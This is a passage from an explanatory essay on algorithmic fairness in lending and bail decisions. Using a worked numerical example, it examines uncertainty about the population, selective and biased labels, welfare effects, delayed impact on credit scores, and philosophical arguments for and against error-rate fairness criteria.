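| Number of people behind each rate | 67 expected repayers in A and 46 in B |
| Margin of error | None, because the example states the probabilities; about 13 points on the gap if estimated from 200 people |
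| Models tried, and data used to choose among them | One set of probabilities, with no selection |
| Outcomes of refused applicants | Known by assumption |

The last four rows most affect how far to trust a curve drawn from real data. Researchers should also say whether the margin of error applies to each point separately or to the whole curve, and publish the points as numbers. Cruz and Hardt released the results for every model they trained, with bootstrap limits, so anyone can redraw their curves or add a new method to them.

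## What if the decision maker is unsure about the population?

The lender in the example knows how many repayers to expect in each cell. A real lender has to estimate this from past records, and a rule that is fair according to those estimates can be unfair in the actual population. The lender learns least about the people it refuses, because it never sees whether they would have repaid.

### Fair on average, unfair in fact

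Suppose the lender thinks that either 10% or 30% of the 50 applicants in B's lowest cell would repay, and that the two rates are equally likely. Its best single estimate is still 20%, so its best rule under equality of opportunity still approves B's two upper cells, A's top cell and 41% of A's middle cell. Under that estimate, the rule approves 78.3% of repayers in both groups.

In fact, B has either 41 repayers or 51, and 36 of them are in the approved cells. B's true positive rate is therefore 87.8% or 70.6%, while A's is 78.3% in both cases. The gap is 9.5 points in B's favour or 7.7 points in A's, but never zero. Here is how that rule compares with some others:

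| Rule | Expected earnings | Gap if 10% would repay | Gap if 30% would repay | Average size of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 68 | 6.2 points for A | 23.4 points for A | 14.8 points |
| Equal according to the single estimate | 64.5 | 9.5 points for B | 7.7 points for A | 8.6 points |
| Approve 77% of A's middle cell | 66.6 | 0 | 17.2 points for A | 8.6 points |
| Equal in both cases | 39.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

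The single estimate gives the right expected earnings, because earnings rise in proportion to the number of people who repay. But it gets the expected gap between groups A and B wrong, because a gap in favour of one group doesn't cancel out a gap in favour of the other.

A lender that relied on the single estimate would overlook the third rule, which has the same average gap as the second and earns 2.1 more. However, the third rule risks a gap of 17.2 points, and it would rank below the second if the lender averaged squared gaps. To be certain of equality, the lender would have to approve 94% of B's lowest cell, which would cost it over 40% of its earnings.

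### Averaging violations or averaging models

Dimitrakakis and colleagues include uncertainty about the population in their measure of fairness. A *model* θ specifies how common each combination of features x, group g and outcome y is in the population. The decision maker has a *belief* β, which assigns each model a probability. The decision maker starts with a prior belief and updates it as data arrive.

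For each model, let

Δ_θ(x, g, y) = P_θ(x, g | y) − P_θ(x | y) × P_θ(g | y).

This is zero for every x if features and group are independent among people with outcome y. If π(d | x) is the probability that the rule gives decision d to someone with features x, the violation under model θ is

F_θ = Σ |Σ_x π(d | x) × Δ_θ(x, g, y)|^p,

where the outer sum covers every decision, group and outcome. This is the measure for a known population, written in terms of features. The two approaches differ in what they average:

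- *Bayesian balance* calculates F_θ for every model and then averages the results, weighted by belief. A rule is Bayes-balanced to level α if this average is at most α^p.
- *Marginal balance* first averages the models into one, the *marginal model*, and then calculates the violation once, as if that model were the truth.

The Bayesian decision maker maximises (1 − λ) × utility − λ × violation, averaged over models. The marginal decision maker maximises the same expression for the marginal model. When λ is 0, the two objectives are identical, because average utility depends only on the marginal model. Any difference between their best rules therefore comes from the fairness term.

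### When only a useless rule is always balanced

A decision maker might prefer a rule that is exactly balanced under every model it considers possible. Dimitrakakis and colleagues prove that such a rule always exists but may be useless. It may have to ignore all features and give everyone the same probability of each decision, even if each model on its own allows a more useful balanced rule.

In the proof, the approval probabilities form a vector with one entry for each feature value. The differences Δ for a given model, group and outcome form another vector of the same length. Balance requires the two vectors to be *orthogonal*, meaning that the products of their corresponding entries add up to zero. The entries of Δ add up to zero, so a rule that approves every feature value with the same probability is orthogonal to every Δ.

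With two groups and two outcomes, one model imposes at most two separate conditions, because the differences for B are those for A with the signs reversed. A rule that treats everyone alike always meets both, and if there are at least four feature values, some other rule does too. Each additional model can add two more conditions. With n feature values, if n − 1 conditions are independent, only a rule that treats everyone alike meets them all. This is also why the group-blind lender, with three cells and a single model, could achieve balance only by approving the same share of each cell.

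Dimitrakakis and colleagues give an example with four feature values, all equally common among people with a given outcome. In each of three models, one group is slightly overrepresented at two of the values and underrepresented at the other two. If r₁ to r₄ are the shares approved at each value, balance requires

r₂ + r₃ = r₁ + r₄ (model 1)

r₁ + r₃ = r₂ + r₄ (model 2)

r₃ + r₄ = r₁ + r₂ (model 3).

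A useful rule can satisfy any one of these equations alone. For example, the lender could satisfy the first by approving half the people with values 1 and 2 and everyone with values 3 and 4. But the first two equations together imply that r₁ = r₂ and r₃ = r₄, and the third then makes all four equal.

The result is the same however slight the overrepresentation is, even though a useful rule would then cause only a tiny violation. Requiring exact balance in every model is therefore too strict, so Dimitrakakis and colleagues use the average violation across models instead. Using the average allows small violations and gives little weight to unlikely models.

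### How far can true balance differ from believed balance?

Dimitrakakis and colleagues also give a bound on the violation in the true population. They call a belief (ε, δ)-accurate if it gives a probability of at least 1 − δ to models that are close to the truth. A model is close if its values of P(x | y, g) and P(x | y) are all within ε of the true ones. If a rule has a violation of at most α with p = 1, under either Bayesian or marginal balance, the theorem states that its true violation is at most

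α + 2 × D × G × Y × (ε + δ),

where D, G and Y are the numbers of decisions, groups and outcomes. With two of each, the slack is 16(ε + δ).

The guarantee is loose. If ε and δ are both 0.01, the slack is 0.32, while the lender's unconstrained rule has a violation of only 0.393. The violation can't exceed 2 in this setting, so the bound is uninformative once ε + δ reaches 0.125. With the 12 groups in the COMPAS experiment, the slack rises to 96(ε + δ).

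The theorem also fails when there are many feature values, because it limits the error at each value but not the total. A correct bound has to grow with the number of feature values. Suppose there are 100 values and two equally large groups, A and B, in each outcome class. The decision maker is sure that both groups are spread evenly over all 100 values, but A is actually spread evenly over the first 50 and B over the last 50. Every believed probability is then within 0.01 of the true one, so ε is 0.01 and δ is 0. A rule that approves people with the first 50 values seems perfectly balanced to the decision maker, and the theorem would limit its true violation to 0.16. It actually approves everyone in A and nobody in B, which is a violation of 2.

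### The experiments

Dimitrakakis and colleagues compared Bayesian and marginal rules in three experiments. Both kinds of rule were group-blind and started from the same prior belief. The program found the Bayesian rule by repeatedly drawing 16 models from the current belief and adjusting the approval probabilities in small steps to improve the average objective. It found the marginal rule the same way, but used the single averaged model. A correct decision was worth 1 and a wrong one 0.

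The first experiment used simulated people with eight feature values, two outcomes and two groups. The decision maker started with eight equally likely models, one of which was true, and then saw 100 observations. Dimitrakakis and colleagues repeated this ten times. The two rules had similar utility, but the Bayesian rule violated the fairness criterion less, and its advantage grew as λ rose. After enough observations, the belief settled on the true model and the difference disappeared, but real decision makers can't count on having the true model among their candidates.

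This setting has eight feature values, so requiring exact balance in every model would probably be useless. Seven independent conditions are enough to rule out every policy except treating everyone alike, and four randomly generated models would normally produce that many.

The second experiment used 6,000 COMPAS records for training and 1,214 for validation. The features, which concerned age and prior convictions, had 141 distinct combinations, and the groups were 12 combinations of sex and race. There were fewer than four training records on average for each of the 1,692 combinations of features and group, so plenty of uncertainty remained. The two rules did equally well when fairness had no weight (λ = 0), as the theory predicts, and the Bayesian rule did better on the combined objective whenever λ was above 0.

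In the third experiment, also on COMPAS data, the decision maker saw a person's outcome and group only after choosing one of the two decisions, as a court learns whether defendants reoffend only if it releases them. The marginal rule got worse, while the Bayesian rule still performed well. The Bayesian rule did better than the marginal rule even when λ was 0. Dimitrakakis and colleagues presume that this is because it takes uncertainty into account, but both rules have the same objective when λ is 0. A likelier explanation is that drawing models at random varied the Bayesian rule's decisions more, which revealed more outcomes. They note that with one draw instead of 16, their program would approximate Thompson sampling, a standard method of exploring by acting on a randomly drawn model.

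The rules in this experiment also optimised only the current step. A decision maker that planned ahead would consider what it could learn from each decision as well as the utility gained. Dimitrakakis and colleagues set out this larger problem, but they did not optimise over several steps because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of steps.

The evidence has other weaknesses. The results appear only as plots, so the size of the differences is hard to judge. The validation set averages about 50 people per combination of group and outcome, and some groups are far smaller. Dimitrakakis and colleagues warn that measuring fairness on such a small set is problematic. Since neither rule could use group membership, the experiments don't measure how much a lender with group-specific thresholds would gain from the Bayesian approach.

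### Meeting a fairness target with some probability

Panero, Wit and Scutari (2026) support the basic point with a different method in *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models*. They fitted regression models that limit how much sensitive attributes may contribute to predictions. The models met this limit exactly at the best estimates of the coefficients, but in simulations the probability that the true unfairness exceeded the limit was above one half. The average excess was slight, but there was some chance of exceeding the limit by 50%.

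They explain this by Jensen's inequality. Their measure of unfairness is convex in the coefficients, so its average over the possible coefficients is higher than its value at the average coefficients. The same effect appears in the lending example, where a rule with no gap at the best estimate has an average gap of 8.6 points.

They also tested the method on two real datasets. They could distinguish models fitted to neighbouring targets with records of 20,800 law students, but with 5,855 COMPAS defendants they couldn't distinguish a model that allowed an unfairness of 0.2 from one that allowed 0.5. The smallest group by race and sex in the COMPAS data had only two people.

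Panero and colleagues conclude that anyone who must stay below a legal limit should aim for a level below it, by a margin that depends on the data. Their measure resembles demographic parity, so their numbers don't carry over to balance. Their advice still applies, because a gap in true positive rates is just as uncertain and depends on outcomes that may be missing.

### Outcomes the lender never sees

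If a lender sees outcomes only for the people it approves, a mistake can last indefinitely. Suppose it wrongly believes that only 40% of B's middle cell would repay. It refuses all 30 people in the cell, so it never learns that 60% would. It loses 6 in expected earnings on every 200 applicants, and B's true positive rate falls from 78.3% to 39.1%.

In *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019), Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues prove in general that if a threshold rule refuses a set of people worth approving, a new rule that looks best on the resulting data may refuse them too. They therefore recommend rules that approve some doubtful applicants at random.

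The lender's fairness statistics won't reveal the mistake either. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, point out that if the lender measures true positive rates only among approved applicants, every group's rate is 100%, so the measured gap in equality of opportunity is always zero.

A lender can instead predict the missing outcomes, but prediction errors distort the measured gap. The measured true positive rate equals the true rate multiplied by the ratio of actual repayers to counted repayers. If 20% of B's lowest cell would repay but the lender predicts 10%, it counts 41 repayers instead of 46 and measures a rate of 87.8% instead of 78.3%. Underestimating how many refused applicants would repay therefore makes the lender look fairer to them. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the true gap is guaranteed to stay below a given limit if the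 measured gap and a bound on the prediction error are each below half that limit, or less if the predictions are poor.

They tested this in a simulated lending market where repaying a loan raised an applicant's credit score and defaulting lowered it. Three existing fairness methods that used only observed outcomes left true gaps of 30 to 41 points, about the same as a method that ignored fairness (38 points). Their own method predicts missing outcomes and encourages the lender to approve kinds of people it has rarely approved before. It cut the gap to 3 points but lowered the lender's final reward from 1,625 to 1,246. These figures appear to include a starting capital of 1,000. If so, the lender's gain fell by about 61%, although the total fell by only 23%.

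Liu and colleagues can avoid assumptions about the missing outcomes partly because they measure fairness by approval rates, which are observable for everyone. Balance and equality of opportunity are harder to handle this way because the missing outcomes affect the fairness measure too.

### The price of finding out

The lender can also reduce its uncertainty by making trial loans. If it lent to ten people in B's lowest cell, it would lose 6 on average. It could then use the number who repaid to judge whether the cell's repayment rate was 10% or 30%, with about a 79% chance of being right.

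Fairness constraints can limit such experiments. *Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2019) studies a lender that must keep the true gap in error rates between groups small at every step, even while it is still learning. The lender first approves everyone, which makes the gap zero in any population and reveals every applicant's outcome. It then uses these outcomes to choose among rules that are very likely to keep the gap small.

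A decision maker who is unsure about the population provably has to lose some utility while learning which rule is fair, whatever method it uses. Two populations can be very similar and yet differ in which of two accurate rules is fair. If the permitted gap is γ, a lender needs roughly 1/γ² applicants to tell them apart. Until then, it must often approve or refuse everyone, which is a sequential counterpart of the theorem about useless rules. Ignoring constants, a limit of ten percentage points requires about 100 applicants, and a limit of one point about 10,000. In the lending example, approving everyone earns 0.13 per applicant, compared with 0.32 under equality of opportunity. The learning period is temporary, so with a fixed limit the average loss per applicant shrinks as more people apply.

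In *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026) report that fairness can improve with little or no loss of profit. They simulated ten quarters of lending using data in which past outcomes were biased. The best method had no fairness constraint, but its objective included an estimated value for refused applicants. Methods that made trial loans differed little from one another.

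It is hard to tell what produced the improvement, because the paper's formulas conflict on the value of a refusal. The general formula counts refusing someone who would repay as a loss, while the training formula counts refusing someone who is likely to repay as a gain. The benefit also depended on the bias in the data, and without that bias the method earned somewhat less than the others.

Lee and colleagues add that random trial loans may be unlawful in some settings, because two people with the same features can get different decisions. They raise the same concern about Dimitrakakis and colleagues' approach, whose rules generally become more random as the decision maker becomes less certain.

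## Does the measured loss represent a real cost, and to whom?

In the lending example, enforcing equality of opportunity costs the lender 3.5 and enforcing balance costs 5.6. These figures assume that the records show correctly who repaid, that the lender can't learn more about its applicants, that only the lender's earnings count, and that lending doesn't change who applies next time. If any of these assumptions is false, the loss may be smaller than measured, turn into a gain, or fall on someone else.

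### When the records are wrong

Suppose the records list a random 20% of B's repayers as defaulters, perhaps because loan officers are quicker to report a late payment as a default when the borrower is from B. The repayment rates in B's three cells appear to be 16%, 48% and 72% instead of 20%, 60% and 90%. The middle cell looks unprofitable, so a lender that trusts the records refuses everyone in it. In the table, accuracy is the share of applicants who would repay and get a loan, or would default and are refused.

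| Rule that looks best in the records | Recorded earnings | True earnings | Recorded accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 54.8 | 62.0 | 75.5% | 74.5% |
| Equality of opportunity | 50.1 | 64.5 | 73.1% | 75.7% |

Equality of opportunity appears to lower the lender's earnings by 4.7, but it actually raises them by 2.5. Without the constraint, the lender approves only 39.1% of the people in B who repay. The constraint makes it lend to B's middle cell again, but also makes it refuse about 18 people in A, as before, so true earnings remain below the 68 that correct records would allow.

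The constraint helps because random errors of this kind don't distort true positive rates. They remove the same share of repayers from every cell, so if the lender approves B's two upper cells, it approves 28.8 of 36.8 recorded repayers, compared with 36 of 46 actual repayers. Both rates are 78.3%. The errors do change false positive rates, because the mislabelled repayers count as defaulters and most of them are in the upper cells. B's false positive rate appears to be 33.5% instead of 25.9%. Enforcing balance on these records would produce true earnings of 63.4, more than with no constraint but less than with equality of opportunity.

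With fewer errors, the constraint is a net cost. If the records mislabel only 10% of B's repayers, B's middle cell still looks profitable, so the unconstrained lender makes the right decisions and equality of opportunity costs the full 3.5. The unconstrained lender makes wrong decisions only when the records mislabel more than one sixth of B's repayers. Even then, the constraint can reduce earnings. At 42%, B's middle cell looks so unprofitable that the constrained lender refuses A's whole middle cell so that it can approve fewer people from B's. It then earns 60.3, compared with 62 without the constraint.

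### When can a constraint undo the bias completely?

Blum and Stangl (2019) prove in *Recovering from Biased Data* that enforcing equality of opportunity when a rule is learned from biased data can recover the most accurate rule. They assume that the most accurate rule selects the same share of each group and makes random errors on the same share, η, of each, so the groups have equal base rates. The data on group A are correct, but the data on group B may omit people, record positives as negatives, or both, at random within each outcome class.

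If the only fault is that a share ν of B's positives appear as negatives, and B makes up a share r of the population, then equality of opportunity recovers the best rule when

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η) > 0.

The first term is the lender's gain in recorded accuracy from making the right approvals in A instead of refusing everyone. The second is the same gain for B, and mislabelling can make it negative. Because the constraint applies to both groups jointly, the correct data on A can outweigh the faulty data on B. For example, if η is 20% and the records mislabel half of B's positives, the condition holds if B is less than three quarters of the population. If B is larger, the constrained rule that looks best on the recorded data refuses everybody. This is worse than no constraint, because an unconstrained lender would still treat A correctly. When B is at most a third of the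 population and η is below a quarter, recovery works for any amount of either fault.

Equalised odds also recovers the best rule when some of B's positives are missing, but not when they are mislabelled, for the reason the lending example shows. Demographic parity can fail when positives are missing, because their absence changes the share of B's records that the best rule would approve. If only the labels are wrong, no one is missing from the data, and the best rule satisfies demographic parity under Blum and Stangl's assumptions. They say that demographic parity fails in both cases, but their counterexample depends on missing people.

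Instead of imposing any of these constraints, one can give B's recorded positives more weight until B's base rate matches A's. This corrects either fault alone, but when both are present, their effects on the base rate can cancel. Suppose a quarter of each group would repay, B's records mislabel half of its repayers as defaulters, and two thirds of B's actual defaulters are missing. A quarter of B's remaining records show repayment, the same as A's rate, so reweighting changes nothing, while equality of opportunity can still recover the best rule.

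*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the theorem to any population and any class of models, provided that the most accurate model in the class is fair and robust and the bias isn't too severe. Requiring the most accurate model to be fair is a strong condition. The lender's best rule doesn't meet it, so the constraint recovers only part of the loss in the lender's case.

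In bail decisions, the counterpart of equality of opportunity is equal false positive rates, and unrecorded offences distort the measured rates. If the police had failed to arrest a random fifth of Broward County's white reoffenders but arrested every black one, some of the white defendants whom ProPublica counted as wrongly labelled high-risk would in fact have reoffended. The true white false positive rate would be about 18% instead of the recorded 23.5%, and the gap between the races would be wider than ProPublica reported. Equalising the recorded rates would leave part of that gap in place.

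### Tests against better labels

In *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), Wick, Panda and Tristan tested the idea by simulation, using demographic parity as the constraint. In one experiment, they treated the reoffending recorded in the COMPAS data as the truth and removed people until the groups had equal base rates. They then corrupted the labels and trained models on the resulting data. Fairer models were less accurate against the corrupted labels but more accurate against the original ones, and their advantage grew with the amount of corruption.

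When Wick and colleagues kept the original difference in base rates, enforcing fairness lowered true accuracy until there was enough corruption, and then raised it. The lending example has the same pattern. Wick and colleagues acknowledge that their main result may seem to follow from assuming that the truth is fair. They answer that purely random decisions are fair too, so fairness alone doesn't guarantee accuracy.

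Fairness constraints can also overcorrect. In another experiment, positive examples from the protected group were made rarer in the training data only. Two methods that enforced parity on those data became unfair to the other group and lost accuracy. A third method avoided the problem by enforcing parity on a separate, unlabelled sample that did not have this bias. *How to be fair?* (2024) interprets the results differently in one respect. It argues that reweighting the training data, one of the two methods that failed, corrects selection bias but not label bias.

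Real datasets with both biased and better labels are rare. *ABCFair* uses one that covers 856 school students. The training labels are people's guesses about how each student would do, and the better labels are the students' actual results. Fairer models were less accurate when scored against the guesses but more accurate when scored against the results, and the methods with the best trade-off on the guesses tended to do worse on the results. This is direct evidence that a published trade-off curve can show a loss of accuracy where there is really a gain, but it comes from a single small dataset, and the school results may themselves contain some bias.

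### Can the decision maker buy its way out?

A trade-off curve also treats the decision maker's information as fixed. Hardt and colleagues argue that their criteria move the cost of poor prediction from the people who are badly predicted to the decision maker, who can respond by investing in better data. We can test the logic by asking how much the lender would pay to find out exactly who would repay in one of its cells:

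| Cell | Value with no constraint | Value under equality of opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| B's lowest cell (10 of 50 would repay) | 10.0 | 12.6 |
| A's middle cell (18 of 30 would repay) | 12.0 | 6.1 |

An unconstrained lender would investigate A's middle cell first, but a lender under equality of opportunity would start with B's lowest cell. Finding the ten good borrowers there adds 10 to earnings directly. It also raises B's true positive rate, which lets the lender approve A's middle cell again. Better information about A loses half its value, because the lender must still hold A's true positive rate down to B's. The lender therefore has the incentive that Hardt and colleagues describe.

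Until the lender makes this investment, some applicants lose out too. The rule that satisfies equality of opportunity at the lowest cost to the lender refuses about 11 people in A who would have repaid, and the ten repayers in B's lowest cell, whose situation created the gap, still get no loans.

Evidence that organisations respond to a constraint by collecting better data is hard to find. None of the studies of real data described earlier tested whether they do. A decision maker can always respond by using the system less, and Amsterdam abandoned its welfare model when the correction failed.

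### What happens to the people being decided about?

The cost figures so far measure what the lender loses. How applicants fare depends on what a loan is worth to them, and the next table compares two assumptions about that. The first is that every loan is a benefit, so we can measure welfare by the number of loans. The second, used in an earlier example, is that a loan is worth +1 to a borrower who repays and −3 to one who defaults, so many loans do harm.

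| Rule | Lender's earnings | Loans (A / B) | Total benefit with defaults at −3 (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 68 | 80 / 50 | 12 / −6 |
| Equality of opportunity, cheapest | 64.5 | 62.4 / 50 | 22.6 / −6 |
| Equality of opportunity, by approving more of B | 46.2 | 80 / 86.3 | 12 / −85.8 |
| Balance of decisions, cheapest | 62.4 | 56.4 / 45.9 | 26.2 / −3.5 |

If every loan benefits the borrower, the balanced rule that loses the lender the least still leaves the lender and both groups worse off than no constraint. If defaults hurt borrowers badly, the same rule makes both groups better off, and their gain of 16.7 exceeds the lender's loss of 5.6. But little of this gain is due to balance itself, since it comes from making fewer loans to people in the middle cell. A lender that ignored fairness and approved only the top cell would earn 56, and the borrowers would gain 42 in total.

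Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, show that a stricter fairness constraint can leave every group worse off. They measure a group's welfare by the share of its members who receive the positive decision. They train a linear support vector machine while limiting the covariance between group membership and signed distance from the decision boundary. Tightening this limit raises the training loss whenever the limit has any effect. Decisions, however, change only when someone crosses the boundary, and sometimes the only change is that someone loses a positive decision. On the Adult data, the welfare of men and women rose and fell as the limit tightened, and some models with tighter limits were worse for both groups than models with looser ones.

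This result is limited evidence about balance for two reasons. The covariance is a convenient substitute for a fairness criterion and doesn't measure error rates. The training loss can also rise without changing any decision, so part of the decision maker's "loss" has no effect on its earnings. The balanced rule in the lending example has neither limitation, and it still reduces lending to both groups. Hu and Chen also show how to infer from a set of decisions the weight that a social planner would have to place on each person's welfare to make the same decisions, so one can ask whose interests a rule favours.

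Liang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithm Design*, ask when it could make sense to harm both groups for the sake of equality. They describe each algorithm by its average loss for each of the two groups. One algorithm is clearly better than another if neither group's loss nor the gap between the two losses is larger, and at least one of the three is smaller. The frontier is the set of algorithms for which no other algorithm is clearly better.

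The shape of the frontier depends on the available information. The information is *group-balanced* if each group has a lower error than the other under the algorithm that is best for it. In that case, an algorithm that raises both groups' errors is never on the frontier, so narrowing the gap can't justify it. The information is *group-skewed* if the same group has the lower error under both groups' best algorithms. Part of the frontier then consists of algorithms that narrow the gap only by raising both errors.

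They give an example in which a yes/no score is wrong for 25% of one group and 33% of the other. Following the score is best for both groups, so the information is group-skewed. An algorithm that can't see group membership can equalise the two error rates only by ignoring the score, which makes it wrong for half the people in each group. If it can see group membership, it can instead raise the first group's error to 33% and leave the second group's unchanged. Similarly, the lender's unconstrained rule is wrong for 21% of A and 24% of B. It can't do better for either group, so it can equalise these rates only by making more mistakes about A.

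Some people might accept a loss for everyone in exchange for more equality. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 31% of subjects preferred a more equal division of money even though everyone received less. Better information can remove the conflict between fairness and accuracy if new features make group-skewed information group-balanced. Liang and colleagues classified two healthcare datasets and found that one was group-skewed and the other was borderline group-balanced.

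The published version, *Algorithm Design* (2026), also considers a regulator who controls which information an algorithm may use, but not the algorithm itself. When the information isn't group-skewed, the regulator can do better by other means, such as adding noise to some inputs, than by banning group membership or any other informative input. The main analysis concerns average errors, and a change that narrows the gap in average errors between groups may still widen the gap in true positive rates.

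### Loans change the next round of applicants

In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), Liu, Dean and colleagues modelled how loans change borrowers' credit scores, with a default lowering a score by twice as much as a repayment raises it. They showed that fairness criteria can harm the disadvantaged group over time.

Two rules that meet the same fairness criterion can have very different effects on the group it was supposed to help. Suppose repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and default removes 150. A loan then raises the borrower's expected score only if the probability of repayment is above two thirds. In the lending example, a loan adds an average of 52.5 points in the top cell, but removes 15 in the middle cell and 105 in the lowest. Without a constraint, B's average score rises by 6 points. If the lender achieves equality of opportunity by approving more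 of B, B's average falls by 32. The rule that achieves it at the least cost to the lender leaves B's gain at 6 and raises A's from 21.8 to 24.4, because it refuses people in A whose scores would have fallen on average.

In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi and colleagues use this model to compare lending rules over two rounds of loans. The lender sets each group's threshold by giving fairness a weight λ, and every choice of λ looks optimal on today's population. The researchers then apply the same thresholds again, after the first round has changed people's scores, and test whether a rule with a higher λ can now be at least as good for the lender and at least as fair as one with a lower λ, and better in one of these respects.

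The answer depends on how one measures fairness. A *Rawlsian* measure includes only the worse-off group's burden, such as its refusal rate, while an *egalitarian* measure, such as balance or equality of opportunity, is based on the difference between the groups. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that small fairness weights are always a poor choice under the Rawlsian measure if disadvantaged applicants at the break-even point end up, on average, in a better state for the lender when they receive a loan than when they are refused.

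For a lender whose gains and losses come only from its loans, this condition holds whenever repayment raises the chance of repaying again. Lending to an applicant at the break-even point costs the lender nothing on average today. If the applicant repays, they become a more profitable customer for future loans. If they default, their score falls and the lender can refuse them next time at no cost. The lender therefore gains in the long run by lending slightly below the break-even point. Its accounts don't include the harm that a default does to the borrower.

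The study simulated 500,000 black and white applicants from the same 2003 credit-score data that Hardt and colleagues used. A default cost five times what a repaid loan earned and lowered the score by 150 points, while a refusal lowered it by 50:

| Points gained by repaying | Smallest fairness weight worth choosing | Threshold for black applicants (about 655 without fairness) | Repayment probability above which a loan raises the expected score |
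|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | 620 | 80% |
| 75 | 0.19 | 580 | 67% |
| 150 | 0.27 | 550 | 50% |

The threshold for white applicants did not change. The last column, calculated from the assumed gains and losses, shows the repayment rate needed for borrowers to benefit as well. If the newly approved applicants repay less often than this, the lender profits in the second round while the applicants' scores fall on average.

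Under the egalitarian measure, the result reversed. As λ increased towards 0.4, the threshold for white applicants rose from about 600 to 700. The lender lost more by refusing more of them than it gained from new black borrowers, and its losses after the first round were lowest when it gave fairness no weight. The lending example shows why this kind of refusal also loses the lender money later. Suppose a borrower who repays moves up one cell and one who defaults moves down one. When an applicant from A's middle cell applies again, they are worth an expected 0.48 to the lender if it approved them the first time, and only 0.2 if it refused.

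These simulations measured fairness by refusal rates, so the egalitarian version corresponds to demographic parity. The theorem also covers a variant of equality of opportunity, which measures the share of the whole group who would have repaid but were refused. For the egalitarian measure, the theorem requires that the lender gain more on the disadvantaged group than it loses on the other, and that the disadvantaged group not overtake the other. All the results cover a single round of changes, and the sizes of those changes are assumed.

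A lender judged by accuracy can also do better when its applicants become less creditworthy, because more of the people it refuses would not have repaid. In the simulation that showed this, defaulting lowered applicants' scores and nothing raised them. Giving fairness more weight in the simulation led to more loans for black applicants who were likely to default.

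## What are the arguments for and against paying the cost?

To decide whether to accept the loss, a lender needs to know more than its size. It also needs a reason to think that unequal error rates wrong someone, and it needs to know which remedies the law allows.

### The case for the criteria

In lending, the argument for equality of opportunity has three premises:

1. Applicants who would repay have a claim to a loan, and the claim is equally strong whatever group they belong to.
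2. People with equally strong claims should have equal prospects of getting what they have a claim to.
3. The lender can't identify the repayers in advance and will refuse some of them. The closest it can come to equal prospects is to make these mistakes equally common in each group.

Balance also requires that defaulters be treated equally across groups, so that neither kind of error falls more on one group. Baumann and colleagues note that claims can rest on desert, need or merit, so the first premise is a moral choice that someone must defend in each setting.

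Much of the disagreement is about that premise. On one view, the ten repayers in B's lowest cell have the same claim to a loan as any other good borrower, even if their records make them look risky. On the other, which Corbett-Davies and Goel defend, claims depend on the available evidence, so people with the same risk have the same claim. If they are right, the unconstrained lender already treats everyone fairly and has no reason to give up 3.5.

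The third premise also has a weakness, because it moves from individuals to group averages. Under the rule that satisfies equality of opportunity with the least loss of utility, a repayer in A's middle cell has a 41% chance of getting a loan, while a repayer in B's middle cell is certain to get one. The rule treats these two people differently even though they have the same outcome and the same risk. A defender of the criterion must therefore explain why group averages matter. One answer is that disadvantages tied to race or sex accumulate over many decisions. Baumann and colleagues accordingly limit their framework to socially salient groups, where membership is plausibly a cause of inequality.

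### Do error rates measure how people are treated?

Corbett-Davies and Goel object to the criteria because of infra-marginality. They argue that unfair treatment shows up in the standard the last person approved had to meet, which error rates don't measure. Suppose 20 more people from B apply to the lender, each with a 90% chance of repaying. If the lender approves them all, B's true positive rate rises from 78.3% to 84.4%, and the gap with A shrinks from 15.8 points to 9.7. By this measure the lender has become much fairer, although it treats every earlier applicant as before.

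The 2023 version of Corbett-Davies and Goel's paper gives a medical example based on a survey of about 15,000 American adults. Diabetes is more common among Asian Americans (11%) than among white Americans (9%). If doctors screen everyone with at least a 1.5% risk, they test 79% of the Asian Americans who don't have diabetes and 67% of the white Americans who don't.

To screen an equal share of both groups (75%), doctors would have to raise the risk threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lower it to 1% for white Americans. Both groups would be worse off, because some Asian Americans at fairly high risk would miss a useful test and some white Americans would take one that isn't worth the trouble. The paper also proves that for almost every set of risk distributions, the best rule violates demographic parity and equal false positive rates. We should therefore expect violations even from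 a decision maker who holds everyone to the same standard.

The argument for a single threshold suits medical screening because the doctor and the patient want the same thing, but a lender and an applicant often want different things. Refusing applicants with a 20% chance of repaying saves the lender money on average, but it also denies loans to those who would have repaid. Even if a single threshold is best for the lender, it may not be best for each applicant.

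Corbett-Davies and Goel say that the average of a group's risk distribution is its base rate, but the shape also depends on which features the decision maker uses. They give the example of redlining, in which a bank judges applicants by neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. In the lending example, the lender could ignore individual records from B and score everyone there at the group's base rate of 46%. The scores would still be calibrated and the threshold would still be 0.5 for everyone, but the lender would refuse all 100 applicants from B. B's true positive rate would fall to zero, yet the lender would still pass a check of the marginal standard.

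A third reply concerns the causes of differences in risk. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* summarises critics who say the argument from the margin ignores unequal schooling, biased hiring and disproportionate policing. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that past discrimination contributes to differences in reoffending, but deny that this makes estimates of a person's current risk wrong. Both points can be true, and the remaining dispute is whether a lender or a court should accept lower utility to offset an injustice it may not have caused.

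### Coins and people

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, tries to show that balance and equality of opportunity aren't necessary for fairness at all. In his thought experiment, each person receives a coin at random and then goes, again at random, to one of two rooms. Each coin has a label stating its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. The results could look like this:

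| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| People whose coins land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Average score of people with heads | 0.6875 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people with tails | 0.3125 | 0.48 |
| People with heads whom the algorithm predicts correctly | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| People with tails for whom it predicts heads | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

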